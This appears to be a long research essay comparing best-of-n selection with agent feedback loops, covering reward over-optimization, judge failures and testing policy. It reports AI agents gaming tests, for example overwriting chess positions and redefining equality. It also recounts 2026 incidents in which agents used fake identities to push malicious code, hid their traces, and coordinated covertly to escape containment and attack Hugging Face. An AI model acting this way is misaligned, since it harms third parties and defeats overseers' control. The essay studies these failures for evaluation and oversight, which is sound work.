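The coefficient α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 for 10 candidates, 1.00 for about 150, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.66 for 60,000. Under this formula, quality therefore falls slowly as the number of candidates increases past the peak.

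Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000, which makes the formula more convincing than one fitted afterwards. Larger judges had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection but didn't over-optimize more. The main weakness is that another reward model supplied the "true" quality scores, so the experiment can't capture the ways that model differs from what people want.

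In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version to test how much selection a given amount of training data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters selected from as many as 8,192 answers. They tuned n, the number of answers, for each judge and recorded the peak gain in quality. This gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

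Their theory also gives a limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the divergence that selection may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, more candidates can help. Once the data term is smaller, the judge provides no further information, and harder selection mostly exploits its mistakes. The curve's exact shape is less certain than the fact that it flattens, because a plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest judge.

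### When best-of-n is good enough

The rise and fall doesn't occur with every judge. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection strengthens. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "inevitability of reward hacking", but the name overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the four cases. In practice, the theorem means there is at most one peak to look for.

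Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal choice. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

C is large if the model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the judge's typical error on the model's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows with n, because the system reaches rarer answers on which the judge may be badly wrong. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the second term is 0.16 for 10 candidates and 0.5 for 100. By 1,000 it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. This bound describes the worst case, but Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which the loss does grow at this rate.

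If the model gives every good answer a reasonable probability, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any method can. The experiments mostly matched this favourable case. With 8,192 samples per question, the smallest judge, which had 1.4 billion parameters, reduced Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with answering once. A judge with 7 billion parameters raised it by 13.1%.

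### Stronger judges

Selection can also fail because a capable judge barely distinguishes between the candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

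The usual check, correlation across all answers, would have missed how weakly GPT-5's scores matched the reference ratings when comparing answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but much of it came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs had identical scores.

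On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly, but only 21.1% when it scored them separately. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. Landesberg found less consistent gains in stricter tests with four candidates.

Judges are also less reliable on some kinds of question, which their average accuracy hides. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a strong scoring method chose correct answers to GPQA questions about 43% of the time, while a single call to a judge picked at random from eight language models reached 46–49%. Forecasts based on each judge's average accuracy overstated the benefit of selection on GPQA about twofold, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

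*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that repeated votes from one judge can't correct errors that the judge makes every time. Majority voting among answers has the same limit.

### A filter followed by a ranking

Many systems first reject unsafe answers with one model and then rank the rest with another. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied how the errors of the two models combine. They proved that even if the filter almost never accepts an unsafe answer, the probability of returning one can approach 1 as the number of sampled answers grows. This happens when the unsafe answers that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high scores from the ranking model.

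In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Llama Guard filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that remained. A third model then classified the top-ranked answers as safe or unsafe. The share classified as unsafe was 9.1% with one candidate per prompt and 13.4% with 256.

The increase came mainly from Beaver's ranking, not from the filter having more chances to make a mistake as the system drew more answers. With 256 candidates, the system had no safe answer to choose from in only 1.6% of cases. In 11.7%, safe answers had passed the filter, but Beaver ranked an unsafe one above them. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers and filter, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%. Selecting from more answers therefore made the system less safe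 with Beaver but safer with Skywork, which an average error rate for the filter would not have predicted.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Finding the right number, n, requires some measure of true quality, and a developer who could measure that cheaply would not need the flawed judge. Khalaf and colleagues suggest measuring it once, on a sample of answers, with a better but more expensive judge. Their program then finds the n at which quality peaks. The best n may differ between prompts, which a single setting can't reflect.

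Another remedy, soft best-of-n, keeps all the candidates but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. For three answers with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, λ = 1 gives probabilities of 49%, 40% and 11%, while λ = 10 gives the first answer 88% and the second nearly all the rest. In one test, researchers set up a judge to be wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

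Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), picks at random from a top fraction of the candidates, such as the best tenth. With the best tenth, an answer can become at most ten times as likely as it was under the model, however inaccurate the judge is. The worthless trick that appears in 1% of answers can therefore make up at most 10% of the results. However, picking at random lowers quality. In the example with normally distributed errors, choosing at random from the top tenth gives an average quality of 1.24, little better than best-of-10, while the best of 1,000 would have reached 2.29.

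Huang and colleagues instead penalize uncertainty, with a method called inference-time pessimism. It limits how far the returned answers can move from the model's own distribution, since the judge is least reliable on answers that the model rarely gives. The method never returns an answer that scores below a set threshold. Above the threshold, the chance of returning an answer grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so drawing more samples no longer makes the selection more aggressive.

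With the judge that had reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, this method kept accuracy at about the level of a single answer. With the best judge, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n did. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its caution setting but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples. With more caution, the method also needs less computation, because it accepts an answer sooner.

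Choosing answers more cautiously can't correct a bad filter's mistakes, and it can make a good judge less effective. Wachi and colleagues applied a similar penalty after their safety filter. With Beaver, the penalty kept the share of unsafe answers closer to that of a random choice among the accepted answers. With Skywork, 8.7% of the answers returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n.

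A developer can also restrict what the judge is allowed to overrule. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) applied two rules to the same scores from a small DeepSeek judge. Compared with a majority vote, one rule lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a stricter one raised it by 6.7. The stricter rule let the judge replace the default answer only if retrieved documents supported the new one. The judge did so in 8 of 30 cases and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If the percentages also come from those 30 cases, they amount to three questions lost and two gained, so the idea of restricting the judge is more interesting than the measured effects.

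### What repeated feedback does

A feedback loop can go wrong even when the model produces only one candidate at each step. In one experiment in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote social media posts to attract engagement. It saw its earlier posts and how they had performed, then wrote new versions. Over repeated cycles the posts became more engaging and also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity.

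In another experiment, the feedback changed the agent's actions rather than its text. An agent told to pay a bill received an error message because the account held too little money. It then moved money from another account without the user's permission. The error message was accurate and the agent responded to it competently, but the message did not mention the need for permission. A single-turn test would miss this failure because the harmful action comes only after the first attempt fails.

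Each failed check gives the agent another chance to take a forbidden shortcut, so the risk adds up over a long run, as it does for ordinary errors. The risk at each step probably also rises as the agent runs out of legitimate approaches.

### Agents that change the test

An agent with access to files may be able to alter the check itself. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told models to beat a strong chess engine and let them use a command line. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game unprompted, for example by overwriting the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

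It is often hard to tell whether an agent cheated to pass a task's tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the median example, a changed test would expect 3.5 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. No program can both follow the instructions and pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

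GPT-5 passed more than half of the software-repair tasks that had been altered to include tests contradicting the instructions. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test inputs or redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, but doing so also removes the feedback that makes an agent loop useful. One weakness of the experiment is that an agent might reasonably take a contradictory test as the latest version of what the user wants. This explanation is more plausible for an agent that changes its program to return the value a test expects than for one that redefines equality.

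### Where the two failures meet

In best-of-n, the candidates are finished texts that can't affect the judge. Selection can go wrong only through errors the judge already makes, on answers the model already gives with some probability. An agent in a loop can create situations that did not exist when the task began, for example by editing a test or emptying an account. Write-protecting the tests or limiting the agent's permissions helps prevent this, but drawing fewer candidates or choosing among them at random does not.

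A loop that also selects among drafts can reach answers that neither looping nor selection would find alone. Suppose drafts of a post vary in how provocative they are, with a standard deviation of 1, and a system keeps the more provocative of two. If each new pair varies around the last draft kept, ten rounds make the posts 5.6 standard deviations more provocative on average. The most provocative of 20 independent drafts would average only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a single draft would reach 5.6 about once in 100 million attempts. Wachi and colleagues suspect for this reason that tree search and self-revision could amplify a filter's errors more than best-of-n does, but their proofs and experiments cover only independent samples.

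Reinforcement learning is such a mixture, because each update starts from a model that earlier scores have changed, and it is the best-measured case. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model's KL divergence from the original grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with log n. Reinforcement learning still reached a slightly higher peak in true quality, so moving further from the original model was not worse in itself, and the researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. They also expected their curves to stop holding once models can deliberately manipulate the judge, which theirs could not do.

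Selecting among agent runs combines the two failures more directly. If an agent tampers with its tests in 5% of runs on a task that it can't solve honestly, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 runs will include tampering. A selector that relies on the test results will then return a tampered run, because no other run passed. Restoring the original tests before scoring stops an agent from benefiting from edits to them, but a program written to recognize the test inputs will still pass.

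## Incidents and audits of deployed agents

In July 2026, agents in two separate tests of hacking ability reached the open internet and acted against people and companies unconnected to the tests. Neither case involved ordinary customers, and in both the models ran with some safeguards switched off. Investigators could read what the agents did and wrote, so the records give a rare view of feedback loops that run for days.

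### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no permitted solution.

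In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

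After each obstacle, the agent used the feedback to choose a new action toward the same goal, like the laboratory agent that moved money to pay a bill. AISI attributes the conduct partly to persistence on a hard task, although some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. The actions took effect before anyone reviewed them. They began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system.

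Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### Replaying the decision

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the agent's behaviour by replaying the run from just before it submitted the code. The agent was working from a summary of its earlier work that contained the same misleading words, so in control terms it had a faulty estimate of the state of the world.

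The researchers made the wording neutral and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator answered the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situation, it needed only around four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The model could evidently draw the right conclusion from the summary, but this didn't change what it did. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack had more effect, though it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where the model might be more likely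 to follow it.

The researchers ran the same replays with other models. Across ten models, the models continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. When a model did stop, it typically left its earlier actions against the maintainer in place, and these still had to be cleaned up, unlike a rejected candidate in best-of-n.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Because the maintainer was real, anyone arguing otherwise had only bad arguments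 to use, so this one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Claude models did.

In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of the 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

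### One set of scenarios, eight models

To see whether the incident was a fluke, the AISI researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it usually gave in its chain of thought when it didn't.

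| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
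| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models could act, read the result and try again, so the loop alone can't explain a range from 0% to 60%. Differences in training probably explain much of it. The last column also matters, because GPT-5.5's clean record may be due more to limited ability than to restraint. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

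The comparison is hard to interpret because some models doubted that their situation was real. Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might act differently if it took them to be real. Newer Claude models often wrote that they might be in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognizing tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

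### The attack on Hugging Face

The other July incident involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a string, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead used a shared internal service as a message board and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

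The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company hadn't planned to release.

OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. Agents first used the service to leave messages in May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. When the service broke down in early July, the people who handled the outage didn't know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and agents had set up a new one by 8 July. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. A Washington Post report listed by the AI Incident Database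 also says staff failed to notice for weeks.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

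Impossible tasks played a large part. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent with an unsolvable task and a large reasoning allowance keeps receiving failure signals, and the loop provides no signal to stop.

The agents also worked for days to get around a check that did not exist. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the benchmark's published description and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version didn't do this, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, whereas METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

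Some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized but went ahead anyway. Another paused over the same concern until a second agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. An agent in a loop receives a message from another agent as one more observation, and OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received in such messages.

### Whether selection played a part

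The many agents in the Hugging Face incident worked in parallel, but they were closer to the communicating teams that Park and colleagues tested than to best-of-n. No selector chose one run and discarded the others, and an agent's failed attempts affected real systems as much as its successful ones. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days on joint projects to get the scorer to accept it.

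Rare behaviour is more likely to appear at least once across many runs. If one run in 10,000 would set up a message board on its own, 20,000 runs have an 86% chance of producing at least one board. In best-of-n, a rare bad candidate matters only if the verifier picks it, but here, once one agent had created the board, any other agent that found it could use it.

Selection during training is a more plausible contributor. OpenAI's review found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorized communication between agents also became more common during such a run. The company says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed to the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no access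 to Anthropic's training data.

None of these accounts traces harm to a system that compared finished attempts and kept the wrong one. This is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a bad answer picked from 1,000 samples looks to the user like any other bad answer once the other 999 have been discarded. Alarms for suspicious traffic and account activity exposed these agents, but a bad answer wouldn't set them off.

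The incidents also cannot show whether a model compared plans internally, although the records contain written comparisons. In one replay, Opus 5 listed evidence for and against the idea that the test's designers had intended the attack. It investigated further, concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked. As with other written reasoning, the comparison may not have determined the result. Mythos 5's answers when asked differed from what it did, which is another reason to be cautious about its stated reasons.

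### Audits with a denominator

Incident reports start from something that went wrong, so finding out how often agents behave this way requires examining a defined set of runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of the company's own records for cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found no other case of similar or worse severity.

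All four incidents in the 481 million transcripts occurred in hacking evaluations from a single partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. In most of the other transcripts, the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. A useful incident rate would count only runs where it had both, because dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but meaningless number.

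Tests that deliberately provide the opportunity can find much higher rates, up to 60% in AISI's 100 scenarios. In another analysis, UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking evaluations. More capable models did not consistently try more or less often, and the institute concluded that training methods, not just capability, substantially shape the behaviour.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI audited it in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. Astra drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's overview gives this ratio but not the counts, and a fall from two flags to one would be weaker evidence of improvement than a fall from 200 to 100. Astra's written reasoning is also less informative, which could explain some of the drop if the monitor relied on it.

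The same two models ranked the other way round in AISI's hacking scenarios, where Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same ordering for a range of attack activities. Both results can be right, because a model could cause less trouble in routine work and still go further when it gets stuck. Most coding tasks have a permitted solution, while AISI's scenarios started from failure and ran without the filters that protect the released product.

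## What the difference means for testing and oversight

The agents in the July incidents did their damage through feedback loops, but that doesn't settle which kind of optimization testers and regulators should worry about more. Writers on AI safety have disagreed about this since 2019, when they were arguing over what counts as an optimizer.

### Whether a dangerous system has to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network that does search is a "mesa-optimizer", and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In the worst case, the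 network cooperates with training only because this serves its own objective.

Hubinger and colleagues were worried about systems that push toward a coherent but unsafe objective. The definition rests on their assumption that search gives a system enough structure to have one, though they conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

They also offered a simple model of when training would produce a network that searches. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the remaining options. The network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and it takes f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself. Each situation then receives

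(P − f(x))/N + x.

Training on more varied work favours networks that search. In an invented example, training can supply 10,000 bits of optimization in total, and it takes x² of those bits to produce a network that supplies x bits itself in each situation. The remaining bits are divided equally among the situations. With 10 situations, the total for each is highest at x = 5, and training directly supplies nearly all of the roughly 1,000 bits. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, out of a total of 125. With 200, the best x is 100, and the network does all the optimizing itself.

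If this view is right, the general-purpose models in present agents should search internally, especially if they can store intermediate results, for example in a chain of thought. They should do so less where outside software already runs a tree search, because the network then gains less from learning to search. The chess network Leela is a partial counterexample, since it normally works inside a tree search and still learned to look ahead.

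In *Selection vs Control*, Demski objected that the definition excludes much more than bottle caps. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, with no apparent internal target. A network could likewise steer strongly toward a bad outcome without comparing alternatives. Demski tentatively expected that such a network would not pose one danger, the explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise.

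Demski withdraws much of that concession in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, arguing that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. A system without search can also keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two. Training might then improve its knowledge of the world while leaving its goal wrong, which is a starting point for deception.

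Richard Ngo, another writer on AI alignment, replied that this broader category includes every highly competent system, so the new term adds little to the word "capable". Demski then narrowed the category to systems that are not completely short-sighted. Demski also gives an argument for the other side, that a network that has learned one harmful habit is unlikely to learn a second that serves the same end unless it represents that end somewhere. On this argument, the warning sign is an explicit goal, whether or not the system uses search.

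Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, which the agent steers toward, instead of a formula that scores every possible outcome. A rocket, for example, steers toward its target without calculating how bad it would be to miss on the left or the right. Ngo thinks people use selection when they are far from a goal and control when they are close to it. A student choosing among plans for becoming a chief executive is using selection, though this may serve an outer control loop that maintains the student's sense of who they are. A commenter objected that the student is still using control, because the student can have only one career. A dancer who performs six dances for a coach and enters the coach's favourite in a competition would be using selection.

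Ngo calls the idea inchoate and doesn't test it on networks. Another commenter gave a working example, the decision transformer, which learns to predict recorded behaviour. When a user asks it for the actions that would come before a win, it plays games fairly well, although it has no reward function and doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to win. An examiner looking for an internal scoring formula wouldn't find one, even though the model pursues a goal to some extent.

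The two views call for different tests. If only searchers are dangerous, testers can be reassured when they find no sign of internal search in a network. If Demski is right, a network that doesn't search can still be dangerous, so testers should instead place obstacles in an agent's way and measure how persistently it returns to the same outcome. In the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities and changed tactics after each setback. Investigators could establish this without knowing whether its network searched, which favours the second kind of test.

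Behavioural tests have limits too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a measurement of goal-directedness may show only how well a formal model fits the system. More practically, a language model may behave well because it recognizes the test, so evidence from inside the network would still be valuable.

### Inspecting candidates before they act

*Control vs Selection*, a short essay that applies Demski's distinction to civilization, gives the example of a builder who compares several blueprints for a house and builds only the best one. An inspector can reject a blueprint before construction starts, but not if the builder works out the design while building.

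Best-of-n gives the same opportunity. When a system has written eight repairs of the median function, a person can read all eight before any reaches the real project. If five of them edit the tests, the rejected repairs give the developer evidence that the model tends to do this, even if the selected repair leaves the tests unchanged.

A feedback loop has no single point at which a person can review the whole plan before the agent acts. Its effects build up over many steps, each of which may look harmless. A person could approve every action, but at 30 seconds each, 200 actions would take an hour and 40 minutes, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. Search is also hard to inspect if the selection happens inside the network, because there are no readable candidates. Recurrent depth, in which a network applies the same layers repeatedly, could move more of the search inside the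 network.

Inspection stops being independent once it influences which candidate is selected. This is the over-selection problem, with the inspector as the verifier. Suppose a task has no honest solution, 2% of candidates cheat in a way that passes the tests, and an inspector catches 90% of the cheats. With a single candidate, the chance that a cheat gets through is 0.2%. If the software draws a new candidate after every rejection, it is effectively searching for the inspector's mistakes. After 1,000 candidates, the chance that a cheat has gotten through is 86%, even though the inspector's catch rate hasn't changed.

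This is a reason to restrict how the system uses inspection, but not to give it up. A developer can choose a candidate with one check, test it with a second check that wasn't used to choose it, and stop if it fails. The second check loses its value if the developer later trains the model to pass it.

Inspection also depends on predicting what a candidate will do. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares two ways of picking a rock from a pile by weight. Comparing rocks directly on a balance requires only that the balance works. Recording every weight in a spreadsheet and searching that adds other sources of error, such as a scale that drifts, corrupted data, or entries matched to the wrong rocks. Many feedback controllers, by contrast, work well even when their model of the system is slightly wrong. A plan can therefore pass inspection and then fail because a file has moved, while an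 agent in a loop would notice the missing file. For consequential work, it makes sense to inspect the plan and also monitor the agent as it carries the plan out.

### One run and a hundred runs

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of runs. An evaluator who tries ten runs has about a 10% chance of seeing a success. Someone who tries 100 runs and can recognize a success has about a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

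Showing that this risk is small takes thousands of runs. After 299 runs without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still give a user with 100 runs nearly the same 63% chance of a success. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate has to be below about 0.05%, and showing this with the same confidence takes about 5,840 runs without a success.

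This calculation requires the success rate for each task, not just the average. A model that scores 1% on a benchmark of 100 tasks may succeed occasionally on all of them, or always on one and never on the other 99. In the second case, repeated runs don't increase the number of tasks it solves.

The strongest objection is that the 63% figure assumes a perfect verifier. An attacker who wants to break into a computer nearly has one, because they can see whether the program gained access. Someone who asks for help with a biological weapon would need a laboratory to check each answer, and without one, 100 plausible protocols might be little better than a single protocol.

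Repeated attempts help an attacker less when defenders can notice the failures. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. On a private copy of the target's software, the attacker can fail 99 times without alerting anyone. Against the live system, if each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of succeeding before they notice is at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many attempts the attacker plans to make. Testing a model over many runs is therefore most important for tasks that an attacker can rehearse in private and check automatically.

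### How system cards treat parallel compute

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. When OpenAI released o3-pro, it referred readers to the card for o3 because the two used the same underlying model. OpenAI explained this reasoning in more detail in its GPT-5 card. GPT-5's "pro" version was the ordinary thinking model with parallel test-time compute, so OpenAI treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies and did not rerun the tests. It made an exception for biology, where the model was close to the company's "High" risk threshold and parallel compute might have raised its scores.

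The policy has a reasonable basis. Parallel sampling doesn't change the model's weights, and a user can already ask the ordinary model the same question many times and have another model pick the best response. If the ordinary model is safe against such a user, the pro version should add little risk. But this reasoning holds only if the original tests included many attempts and a good way of choosing among them, because a test of single answers is a poor proxy for a product that chooses among several. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, objected to the missing card for o3-pro, arguing that a system card should cover more than the model.

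### Longer runs

A test can also understate ability by stopping an agent too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow hacking challenges needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some needed up to 50 million. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

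The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates how long a hacking task, in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, this is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. On medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, which is also where feedback control works best.

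Tillman sees a deeper problem in compute extrapolation, a model's ability to benefit from more computation per task than it used in training. According to the full essay in Forethought's *ForeWord*, an evaluator would only have to match the largest amount used in training if a model lacked this ability, but no fixed budget is certain to reveal everything that a model with it can do. Evaluators of such a model could show only that a danger is absent below a certain level of spending, and they could afford to test at high levels in only a few fields.

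*The Markovian Thinker*, a 2025 experiment that provides the essay's clearest evidence, compared two versions of a small model. One was trained on chains of thought of up to 24,000 tokens. The other wrote in chunks, and after each chunk the software deleted all but the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning. On a mathematics competition, the first version levelled off at about 30% near its training limit, while the second was still improving at 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%. This is a modest gain on one kind of problem, but it shows that how a model manages its context can affect whether extra computation is useful.

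Tillman sets aside best-of-n sampling as a weak way to use more computation, because reliable verifiers are often missing and extra samples don't lengthen any single line of reasoning. This is reasonable for open-ended research but not for hacking, where a program can often confirm success. For such tasks, evaluators have to consider both longer runs and more runs.

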